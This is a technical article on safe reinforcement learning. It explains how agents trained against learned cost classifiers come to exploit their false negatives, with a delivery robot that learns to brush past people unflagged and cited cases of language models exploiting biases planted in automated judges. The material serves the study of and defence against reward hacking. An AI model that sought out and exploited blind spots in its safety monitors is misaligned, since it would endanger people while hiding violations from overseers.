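# How Policies Exploit the Errors of Learned Cost Classifiers in Safe Reinforcement Learning

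## What a learned cost classifier is and how an agent is trained against it

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that learns by trial and error, tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a limit. The cost is a number that measures how unsafe an action is in a given situation. In benchmark problems, a programmer specifies the cost. In other problems this may not be possible, so engineers train a model, called a learned cost classifier, on examples that people have marked safe or unsafe, and use its output in place of the true cost. Every classifier makes mistakes, and an agent trained against one may settle on unsafe behaviour that the classifier fails to flag.

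Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements and wants them not to come too close to people. Distance alone is a mediocre guide to what counts as too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of personal space defines an intimate zone under 0.45 metres, a personal zone up to 1.2 and a social zone up to 3.6. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, still lists these zones. But the company can't ban its robots from the personal zone, because a robot has to enter it to hand something over, as Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. Distance also doesn't predict people's comfort very well. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway and rate their comfort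 from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, minimum distance correlated with the ratings at 0.219, about the same as the robot's speed at 0.214. The projected time to a collision had the strongest correlation. The timing of the robot's movements matters too. In a ten-person pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), on delivery robots in residential buildings, participants felt that a robot moving aside 6 metres away had come uncomfortably close, and some found the same manoeuvre at 10 metres confusing.

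Operators do recognise the problem when it happens. In *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), supervisors took over whenever their robot walked "too close to people around", which the paper doesn't define further. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), operators of a food-delivery robot step in when its behaviour looks unsafe or socially inappropriate. So the company drops the rule, asks its operators to label camera frames safe or unsafe, and trains a classifier on the labels.

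### The problem the agent solves

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state $s$ (here the camera frame and whatever else the robot senses) it gives a probability to every action $a$. The reward $r(s,a)$ might be metres of progress towards the customer. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the state and action are unsafe and 0 if they are safe. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, combines these into one task: maximise the expected total reward while the expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$. Both totals discount the future, so that a step $t$ moves ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, with $\gamma$ a little under 1. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the task as

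$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The limit $d$ applies to an average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that when $d$ is above zero, a policy may visit very costly states as long as it does so rarely.

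How often a policy gets anywhere is what its occupancy measure records. This is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state and action:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

The occupancy measure $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1, and the constraint becomes $\sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)d$. If the cost is always 0 or 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 2$, the robot may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time being unsafe. Changing the policy changes the occupancy measure. For example, a robot that learns to cut through bus queues encounters different scenes from one that keeps to the kerb.

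### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to collect come from a person stopping the robot, since anyone testing robots gathers these anyway. For *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) ran a small wheeled robot along 17.4 kilometres of pavement while someone followed with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway. A reading every half metre gave 34,800 data points and 1,926 takeovers. Data points without a takeover counted as acceptable by default. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier methods make this assumption, treating the lack of an intervention as an endorsement.

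Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that the people supervising their simulated agents sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. The steps before a takeover are therefore a mix of safe and unsafe ones, and runs that nobody interrupted also contain unlabeled unsafe steps. *ValueFormer* (2026) corrects for the delay by starting the unsafe label 1.5 seconds before every takeover and ignoring the frames from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it during training. This correction can't label unsafe steps in runs where nobody took over. A takeover also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. For example, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe a simulated lander whose supervisor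 stops it for descending too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid every stop by staying away from the ground.

People can also label states afterwards from recordings. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use the example of a cleaning robot whose owner says, between runs, which actions are safe and which would send it down the stairs. The owner can judge only states that the robot has already observed. Yes-or-no labels also give little information about the states between the labelled examples. If the safe examples are bunched at one end of a line and the unsafe ones at the other, the boundary could be anywhere in the gap, whereas graded scores would let a learner extrapolate from the trend. Labelling whole segments of a run saves labour but doesn't show which moment made a segment unsafe. Raters also differ. For their collection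 of robot trajectories, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues dropped 14 of the 34 people who answered every control question, 8 for contradicting themselves and 6 for straying too far from the average opinion.

Safe demonstrations contain no unsafe examples, so an algorithm has to infer them. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues survey, it computes the most rewarding route, marks the states on it that the expert avoided as unsafe, and repeats until its route matches the expert's. Each unsafe label is a guess based on what the expert did not do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call the problem ill-posed and say that it typically leads to constraints that forbid everything the expert did not do. The comparison also misses dangerous states that are not on any high-reward route. Generating the missing examples can be unreliable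 too. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) examines a method that tries actions from each expert state and labels the resulting states unsafe. On a simple pendulum, many of those "unsafe" states were right next to safe ones.

Recorded failures are real unsafe examples, but they may not include every kind of failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a failure classifier on logged robot runs with a label at each step. One of the tasks is Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a wooden tower, and most of the ways the tower can fall never occur in the log.

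### The training loop

Whatever the source of the labels, training goes roughly as follows.

1. People label a set of states and actions. The distribution from which these came is the label distribution, and it usually reflects whatever policy was driving at the time.
2. A learning algorithm fits a classifier that gives each state and action a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is to be unsafe.
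3. The engineers pick a decision threshold. Above it the predicted cost $\hat c(s,a)$ is 1, below it 0.
4. The training program puts $\hat c$ wherever the CMDP had $c$. From here on the true cost plays no part.
5. The agent acts for a while, and the program compares the predicted total cost with $d$. If the total is too high, it raises the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an adjustable weight on predicted cost. If there is room to spare, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero.
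6. The policy changes so as to earn more reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, and the program goes back to step 5.

Writing $J_r$ for expected total reward, $J_{\hat c}$ for expected total predicted cost and $\eta$ for a small step size, steps 5 and 6 amount to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\hat c}(\pi) - d)\big), \qquad \pi \leftarrow \text{a policy with higher } J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_{\hat c}(\pi).$$

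The multiplier sets the size of the penalty for flagged behaviour, and it rises until the penalty outweighs the reward the agent gains by exceeding the limit. Many algorithms estimate the total in step 5 with a cost critic, a separate model that predicts future cost and has errors of its own.

Some teams return to step 1 and collect new labels during policy training. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with two small sets of runs, one safe and one unsafe, and have an expert label new runs of each learned policy. Others use a frozen classifier, which gets no new labels during policy training. Li and colleagues compared the two arrangements, using a graded cost learned from safety labels and comparisons between runs. On Goal, a simulated navigation task with a true cost limit of 20, the agent settled at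 a cost of 18.50 with fresh labels and 22.70 without. On a second task, Push, the cost was also lower with fresh labels, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, so the Push result adds little evidence.

### Errors that hide and errors that show

A false negative is an unsafe state or action that the classifier calls safe. A false positive is a safe one that it calls unsafe. (Some papers swap the names. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the false-positive rate is the share of unsafe steps that a model judged feasible.) For a cost of 0 or 1, the occupancy measure ties both errors to the constraint:

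$$\sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi c \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi \hat c \;+\; \rho^\pi(\text{false negatives}) \;-\; \rho^\pi(\text{false positives}).$$

The left side is the true share of time spent unsafe, but the training loop measures only the first term on the right. Suppose the delivery robot's predicted share is 2 per cent, exactly at its limit, and it spends another 5 per cent of its time brushing past people, which the classifier misses. With no false positives, the true share is 7 per cent. The problem gets worse if the policy replaces flagged violations with unflagged ones, because the predicted cost then drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, and training gives reward more weight relative to cost.

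A false positive has the opposite effect and makes the agent too cautious. The robot takes a long detour around a shop-window mannequin and delivers the parcel late. This lowers the reward, which everyone is watching, so somebody investigates.

On Goal, Li and colleagues trained one agent against a learned cost that ran too low and another against a learned cost that they think ran too high. The first agent had a true cost of 26.97, over the limit of 20, and a return of 24.26, the highest of the four methods they tested. The second had a true cost of 8.20 and a return of only 5.78, while an agent with access to the true cost earned 23.50. Both agents met the limit on their learned cost. The cost that ran too low was not a yes-or-no classifier, and Li and colleagues attribute its error to a misjudged spread of total costs rather than individual false negatives, but the effect on the constraint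 is the same.

Raising a cost classifier's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a classifier to imitate a person who blocked catastrophic moves in Atari video games. Because they wanted almost no false negatives, they proposed starting with a very low threshold, accepting many false positives, and raising it until the agent could learn the game. Their classifier vetoed actions instead of feeding a cost into a CMDP, but a threshold works the same way in both. People using this procedure notice when the agent is too timid and raise the threshold to fix it, but they can easily overlook that each increase lets more false negatives through.

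### States unlike the training data

Adjusting the threshold helps little with out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those in the classifier's training data. If the operators labelled frames from weekday mornings, a festival crowd at night is such a state. The classifier still returns a score, which can be confidently low. Policy training makes such states likely to come up, since the agent reaches new states as it learns. For this reason, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) has people label runs that contain enough unfamiliar states.

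Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. Its world model, a network that predicts what the car's camera will show next, had no training data on entering one of them. When used to simulate driving into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot outside. This is an error in predicting the next state rather than a cost classifier's false negative, but a classifier that judges such predictions will approve driving into the unsafe region.

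Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and would shrink with more of it. Uncertainty from noise in the world can remain, since whether a pedestrian will step left or right may stay unpredictable even after a million examples. Seo and colleagues separate the two with an ensemble, which is several networks that start from different random values and train on the same data. The situation is noisy if every network predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, but if their predictions differ from one another, data are lacking and the robot treats the situation as a possible failure. This method also needs a threshold, here for how much the networks can disagree. If it is too strict, the robot avoids harmless new situations, and if it is too loose, the robot misses real hazards.

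Engineers usually report a classifier's accuracy on held-out states from the label distribution. But the constraint depends on $\rho^\pi(\text{false negatives})$, an average over the states that the trained policy visits, and every pass through the loop changes that policy. An error that affects one labelled frame in a thousand may stay that rare, but if it occurs on the quickest way through a crowd, the agent earns reward by going there more often. A rise in false negatives for that reason is exploitation rather than chance error. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a new robot policy exposed an error already present in a frozen classifier of task success.

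## Errors in judging a state and errors in predicting the future

A policy can exceed its cost limit because of errors in either of two models. The cost proxy $\hat c(s,a)$ is any stand-in for the true immediate cost, such as the classifier that the delivery company trained on its operators' labels. The cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted cost that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. Suppose the robot brushes past a pram in a narrow alley. The proxy may have rated this as safe, or the critic may not have learned that turning into the alley leads to meeting the pram at the far end. More driving can correct only the critic's error.

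### How the proxy's errors reach the critic

For the true cost, the critic satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties its value at one step to its value at the next:

$$Q_C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy picks there. In the training loop, the critic learns to satisfy the same equation with $\hat c$ in place of $c$. Call the exact solution of that second equation $Q_{\hat c}$. Subtracting one equation from the other and following the policy forward gives

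$$Q_C(s,a) - Q_{\hat c}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\hat c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

If costs are 0 or 1, a false negative $t$ steps ahead adds $\gamma^t$ to this gap and a false positive subtracts $\gamma^t$. Even unlimited data and zero fitting error would not shrink the gap, because the critic never receives $c$.

Suppose, for example, that a robot moves one cell per step along a corridor of ten cells. The tenth cell contains a hazard with a cost of 1, and the run ends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true discounted cost from the first cell is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39.

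Suppose first that the classifier recognises the hazard and the critic starts at 0 everywhere. On the first run, the robot reaches the tenth cell and receives a cost of 1, and the critic's value there rises to 1. On the second run the ninth cell gets a value of 0.9, and on the third the eighth gets 0.81. If the program overwrites old values with new ones, the first cell has the right value after ten runs. A neural network critic takes longer, but every run includes a cost that it did not predict, which is the evidence it needs to learn.

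Now suppose the classifier misses the hazard and assigns the tenth cell a cost of 0. The ninth cell's value is then 0.9 times 0, and so on back to the start, so a perfect critic returns 0 for every cell. The robot can run into the hazard any number of times without producing any training error.

### Finding out which model is wrong

In practice the critic is a network $\hat Q$ that only approximates $Q_{\hat c}$, so its total error has two parts:

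$$Q_C - \hat Q \;=\; \underbrace{(Q_{\hat c} - \hat Q)}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(Q_C - Q_{\hat c})}_{\text{proxy error}}.$$

Each part has its own test.

1. Run the current policy afresh, add up the discounted predicted costs along each run, and compare the average with the critic's estimate at the start. Any difference beyond sampling noise is critic error. This needs no human labels.
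2. Draw frames at random from those same runs, including frames that the classifier called safe, and ask people to label them. Disagreement between the labels and the predicted costs is proxy error, apart from the labellers' own mistakes.

In the corridor the results look like this:

| What is wrong | Critic at the start | Summed predicted costs | Human label at the hazard | Predicted label there |
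|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.39 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Critic only | 0 | 0.39 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Classifier only | 0 | 0 | unsafe | safe |

The runs have to be fresh because the critic's estimate applies to one particular policy, and older runs come from earlier policies. Fresh labels are needed too, because the classifier already fits the old ones. Step 2 also takes the most work. If people label 300 random frames and find no false negatives, the true share could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a discount of 0.99, that share amounts to a total cost of 1, half the limit of 2 used earlier for the delivery robot.

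Finishing both steps before repairing anything is safer because the two errors can cancel each other out. Suppose an engineer installs a new classifier that misses the hazard, while the critic still returns 0.39 because it was trained on the old one. Step 1 then shows a critic error. Retraining the critic removes that error, but it also removes the robot's only warning of the hazard.

### Why critics underestimate cost

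Critics have their own characteristic error, which is to underestimate cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how an agent reduces cost. When the agent is over its limit, training favours the action with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is on average too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.39, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.29 three times out of four and 0.49 otherwise, which averages 0.34. The Bellman equation then carries the underestimate back to earlier steps.

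Gao and colleagues checked this using essentially step 1. For two standard algorithms, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics' estimates were consistently too low across several environments. Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The weight on this extra cost increases when the critic's estimates are below the costs measured in sampled runs and decreases when they are above. In simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE reduced violations and brought the critic's bias close to zero. Adding a fixed amount to every cost did worse, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3.

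This method can't correct a wrong cost. A state enters the memory only if its supplied cost is positive, and a hazard that the classifier misses gets a cost of 0. In the corridor, the memory would stay empty. A missed hazard that resembles a remembered one receives some extra cost at first. But the critic's estimate is then higher than the sum of the supplied costs, so the method treats it as an overestimate and reduces the weight. Gao and colleagues note that their simulators supply costs without noise. For noisy costs, they suggest deciding what to remember by a state's expected total cost, which smooths out isolated mistakes. But that total is also wrong if the classifier misses the same hazard every time.

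In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train critics that each predict a distribution of possible total costs, then pool the predictions and discard the lowest ones. This worked on simulated running robots with a speed limit. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding predictions could hold back learning, so they kept them all and trained the policy against a pessimistic estimate. The critics' bias eventually went to zero, but they underestimated costs early in training and the agent exceeded its limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is underestimation, more than how the agent explores. Bias in these experiments is measured against the simulator's true cost. Critics trained on a learned proxy could have zero bias relative to the proxy and still mispredict the true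 cost.

The older theory does not fully cover even the critic's own error. The guarantee in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) assumes an optimal critic, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) acknowledges that its theory can't precisely account for the network's errors early in training.

### Two cooking tasks

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built one robot-arm task for each kind of error. Their robot's world model compresses camera images into an internal state $z$ and predicts how $z$ changes with each action. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative for failures and positive otherwise. In one of the two tasks a critic sits on top of it, following the design of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space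 Reachability Analysis*. In its simplest form,

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}.$$

This critic records the worst moment ahead under the best available actions, whereas the critic in a CMDP adds up costs. Both depend on the classifier in the same way. If $\ell$ is positive at a hazard, that hazard can't make $V$ negative. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an optimal solution gives assurance only with respect to the data used to build the world model and the classifier. *When World Models Lie* (2026) builds on the same pair of models.

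In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax passes 72°C. A colour camera shows little about temperature, while an infrared camera shows it directly. With only the colour camera, the robot can't determine whether its current state is safe, which Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call an estimation gap. The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 85 per cent of trials with colour alone.

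The details suggest that false positives caused this, rather than false negatives. On average, the colour-only system took over from the normal controller before the wax overheated, but then failed to lift the pan. When the researchers had the model predict the outcomes of recorded action sequences, it wrongly predicted a violation 14.9 per cent of the time and wrongly predicted safety only 1.8 per cent of the time. In one example it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax, so the critic had little basis for rating lifting above waiting. A proxy's false positives can therefore also lead to unsafe behaviour if they occur for the action that would have prevented the accident.

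In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and must not spill any rice. The colour camera shows a spill as soon as it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full, so this is a prediction gap. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with an added touch sensor made this mistake once. This task used no learned critic, so the error came from the world model's forecast.

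To tell the gaps apart, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Colour images scored 0.221 for the wax and 0.962 for the rice, and infrared images scored 0.801 for the wax. A classifier on the colour images of wax was still right 87 per cent of the time, so accuracy was a poor guide to how much uncertainty the images removed. This test resembles step 2 of the diagnosis, but it used recorded data instead of new runs of the policy under test.

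The remedies differed as well. For the wax, the researchers trained the model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only the colour camera, although it often acted earlier than it needed to. The colour images still contained no more information about temperature, so more labels on them would have helped little. For the rice, the researchers lowered the predicted risk at which the robot abandons a pour. With a full bottle it then spilled in 14 per cent of runs, close to the target of 12. But it also left an empty bottle untilted in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for the model with touch.

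### Classifiers that predict and critics that classify

Some models fall between cost classifiers and critics, such as a classifier that predicts whether a failure will occur within the next $k$ steps, as in the intrinsic fear model of 2016. At $k=0$ this is a cost classifier, and as $k$ grows it turns into a critic. With $k=3$, for example, the classifier flags cells seven to ten of the corridor. If engineers use its output as the cost in a CMDP, the same hazard counts four times and the discounted total from the start is 1.83 instead of 0.39, so they would have to reset the limit $d$ to match.

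A bigger difficulty is that the labels depend on the policy that produced them, since a state that leads a clumsy policy to failure can be harmless for a skilled one. Suppose the eighth cell has a side door. A new policy that leaves through it never meets the hazard, but still incurs a total cost of 1.01 for cells seven and eight because the old policy kept going from there. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining its target as whether the present policy would fail to complete the task if it continued.

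*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that scores the current image with a predictor that estimates what the detector's internal representation will be after the robot's next few actions. The detector's frozen output layer then turns this estimate into a risk. The predictor does use the actions. When the researchers swapped in actions from another run of the same task, a score that rewards early and correct alarms fell from 0.683 to 0.618. But its forecasts depend on the frozen layer, much as a critic depends on its proxy, although the predictor also learns directly from how runs ended.

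Even the detector partly predicts the future, because its training labels rise steadily from 0 at the first frame of a failed run to 1 at the last. An image from halfway through gets a label of 0.5, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet.

Safety critics cause the opposite confusion, since their output can look like a classifier's. The critic in *Recovery RL* (2020) learns from a signal that is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise:

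$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

The factor $(1-c)$ ends the count at the first violation, so the output stays between 0 and 1. At the start of the corridor it is again 0.39, a discounted probability of failing later. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) makes the output exactly 0 or 1, where 1 means that the policy has some chance of ever reaching a failure. The first cell of the corridor then gets a 1, though nothing there is dangerous. A person labelling a photograph of that cell would call it safe, and step 2 would wrongly record a false positive. To avoid this error, labellers need to judge the same thing the model predicts, which here is whether the policy could ever reach a failure from that cell.

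To tell whether a model judges a state or predicts the future, we can keep the scene fixed and imagine a different policy or robot. If the correct output changes, the model is predicting the future, whatever it is called.

### What demonstrations reveal about a constraint

This check matters most for constraints inferred from safe demonstrations. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, one metre from the kerb. The car hasn't hit anything, but no braking or steering can prevent a collision. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable. Which states are irrecoverable depends on which states people decide are unsafe and on how well the car can brake and steer.

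Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that no number of safe demonstrations can reveal whether an expert meant to avoid only states in which failure has happened or also those from which it is unavoidable. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of states in which failure has happened. The backward reachable tube of $\mathcal F$ contains $\mathcal F$ and every state from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who never enters $\mathcal F$ can never have entered the tube, since from there the expert would have ended up in $\mathcal F$. Anyone who avoids the tube also avoids $\mathcal F$, which lies inside it. A rule against entering $\mathcal F$ therefore permits exactly the same behaviour as a rule against entering the tube.

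The second half of the argument shows which set the algorithm picks. Inverse constraint learning compares the expert with a learner that pursues the same reward without a constraint. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho^{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho^{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where each $\rho$ is an occupancy measure, here over states alone. Assume that both behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them. The learner then goes everywhere, and the expert goes everywhere except the tube. The ratio is infinite on the tube and finite elsewhere, so the algorithm marks the whole tube as unsafe.

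This result holds exactly only if the solver is perfect and the expert covers the entire safe region. Real experts leave gaps, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* notes that the learned constraint can also include the safe states in those gaps.

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that steers around a round obstacle. They used an agile version, which could turn and change speed quickly, and a sluggish one. For each version, they trained experts on about 200 start-goal pairs, inferred a constraint from the demonstrations, and separately computed the true tube on a fine grid. The learned sets looked similar to the computed tubes, and the sluggish car's set was larger. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may be why the difference between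 the tube and the obstacle went unnoticed. The experiment covers a single simple system, and the match to the tubes is mostly visual, so the mathematical argument gives the idea stronger support.

A constraint learned in this way contains the dynamics of the robot it was learned on, which matters if someone reuses it on another robot. An agile robot that reuses a sluggish robot's constraint will be too cautious, because it will avoid states that it could easily escape. A constraint learned on a very agile robot is close to $\mathcal F$ itself, so a policy trained on a slower robot can use it without extra caution and will learn to brake earlier.

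Qadri and colleagues also say that moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one causes excess caution. This claim looks too strong if the robots differ only in how hard they can steer and accelerate. The moderately agile robot can copy any manoeuvre that keeps the sluggish one safe, so no state along that manoeuvre is in the agile robot's tube. The borrowed constraint therefore doesn't rule out anything the sluggish robot could safely do.

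All of this assumes that the new robot plans ahead. If an engineer instead uses the agile robot's constraint as an emergency stop on a heavier robot, the stop triggers only when the agile robot could no longer have avoided the crash, which is too late for the heavier robot to brake.

Qadri and colleagues propose removing the effect of the dynamics by collecting demonstrations from several different robots and keeping only the states that all the inferred constraints forbid, but they do not test this. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) models the dynamics separately. When the mathematical form of the constraint is known, its method first learns how the system moves and then infers the constraint's parameters from the demonstrations. Errors in the learned dynamics can therefore distort the recovered constraint, and the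 paper analyses by how much.

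## How optimisation finds the classifier's errors

An agent can exploit a cost classifier's errors without knowing what they are. If the classifier labels an unsafe behaviour as safe, and that behaviour earns more reward than the safe alternative, trial and error will make it more frequent.

### One update at a time

Suppose the delivery robot regularly meets a bus queue that stretches across the pavement. It can wait for a gap, which is safe and earns a reward of 0.2. It can push through the queue, which earns 1, but the classifier flags this. Or it can squeeze behind the glass shelter, brushing past the people there. This also earns 1, and the classifier fails to flag it.

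The robot starts from a base policy, its policy before any optimisation against the classifier. This policy waits on 90 per cent of visits, pushes through on 9 per cent and squeezes behind the shelter on 1 per cent. With a Lagrange multiplier of 2, a visit's score is its reward minus twice its predicted cost. Waiting scores 0.2, pushing through scores −1, squeezing behind the shelter scores 1, and the average visit scores 0.10. Training then goes like this:

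1. The policy chooses at random according to its probabilities, so about once in a hundred visits the robot squeezes behind the shelter.
2. The classifier returns 0, no penalty arrives, and the visit scores 1.
3. The learning algorithm compares each score with the average. Squeezing behind the shelter beats it by 0.9 and waiting beats it by 0.1, while pushing through falls short by 1.1.
4. The update makes the behaviours that beat the average more likely, and the size of the change depends on the margin.
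5. On later visits the robot squeezes behind the shelter more often, which gives the algorithm more high-scoring examples to learn from.

In the data that the algorithm receives, a missed violation is indistinguishable from a good shortcut.

### Reachable, systematic and profitable

A policy learns to exploit a false negative only if the agent can reach the error, the error recurs when the agent returns, and the resulting behaviour earns more reward than the behaviour it replaces.

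Whether a policy reaches an error depends partly on chance. A robot that squeezes behind the shelter on one visit in a hundred has a 99.3 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 500 visits. If the gap opened only after ten particular moves in a row, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the robot would need about ten billion visits on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on language models, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in an automated judge. The model being trained began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

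The error also has to be systematic, meaning it depends on something the agent can reproduce. If the classifier missed people behind the shelter only one time in ten, at random, a robot that kept going back there would still be penalised on about nine visits in ten.

How much a policy gains from a classifier's error depends on the reward as well as the classifier. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, isolated the effect of the reward in an experiment with language models. They sampled 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections that test models for harmful behaviour. A learned filter removed answers that it judged unsafe, and a learned reward model picked the highest-scoring answer from the rest. With one reward model, the share of picked answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1 per cent with a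 single candidate to 13.4 per cent with 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8 per cent. The candidates and the filter's mistakes were the same both times, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the unsafe answers that the filter had missed.

A gentler selection rule, which stayed closer to a random choice among the accepted answers, did worse with the second reward model, at 8.7 per cent. With that model, selecting more strongly for reward led away from the unsafe answers. The experiment used selection rather than training, and a filter rather than a cost with a multiplier. But an unsafe answer that passes the filter corresponds to a cost classifier's false negative, and the result suggests that we cannot tell from the classifier alone whether an agent will exploit it.

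### The exponential tilt

It is possible to calculate how far the missed behaviour will spread. Engineers often keep a new policy close to the base policy $\pi_0$ by charging it for moving away. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_b \pi(b)\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)},$$

where $b$ runs over the possible behaviours. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours things that $\pi_0$ rarely does. With a price $\beta$ on this distance, the agent maximises

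$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda\hat c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(b)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(b)\,e^{(r(b)-\lambda\hat c(b))/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(b)-\lambda\hat c(b)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_0(b)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

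$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

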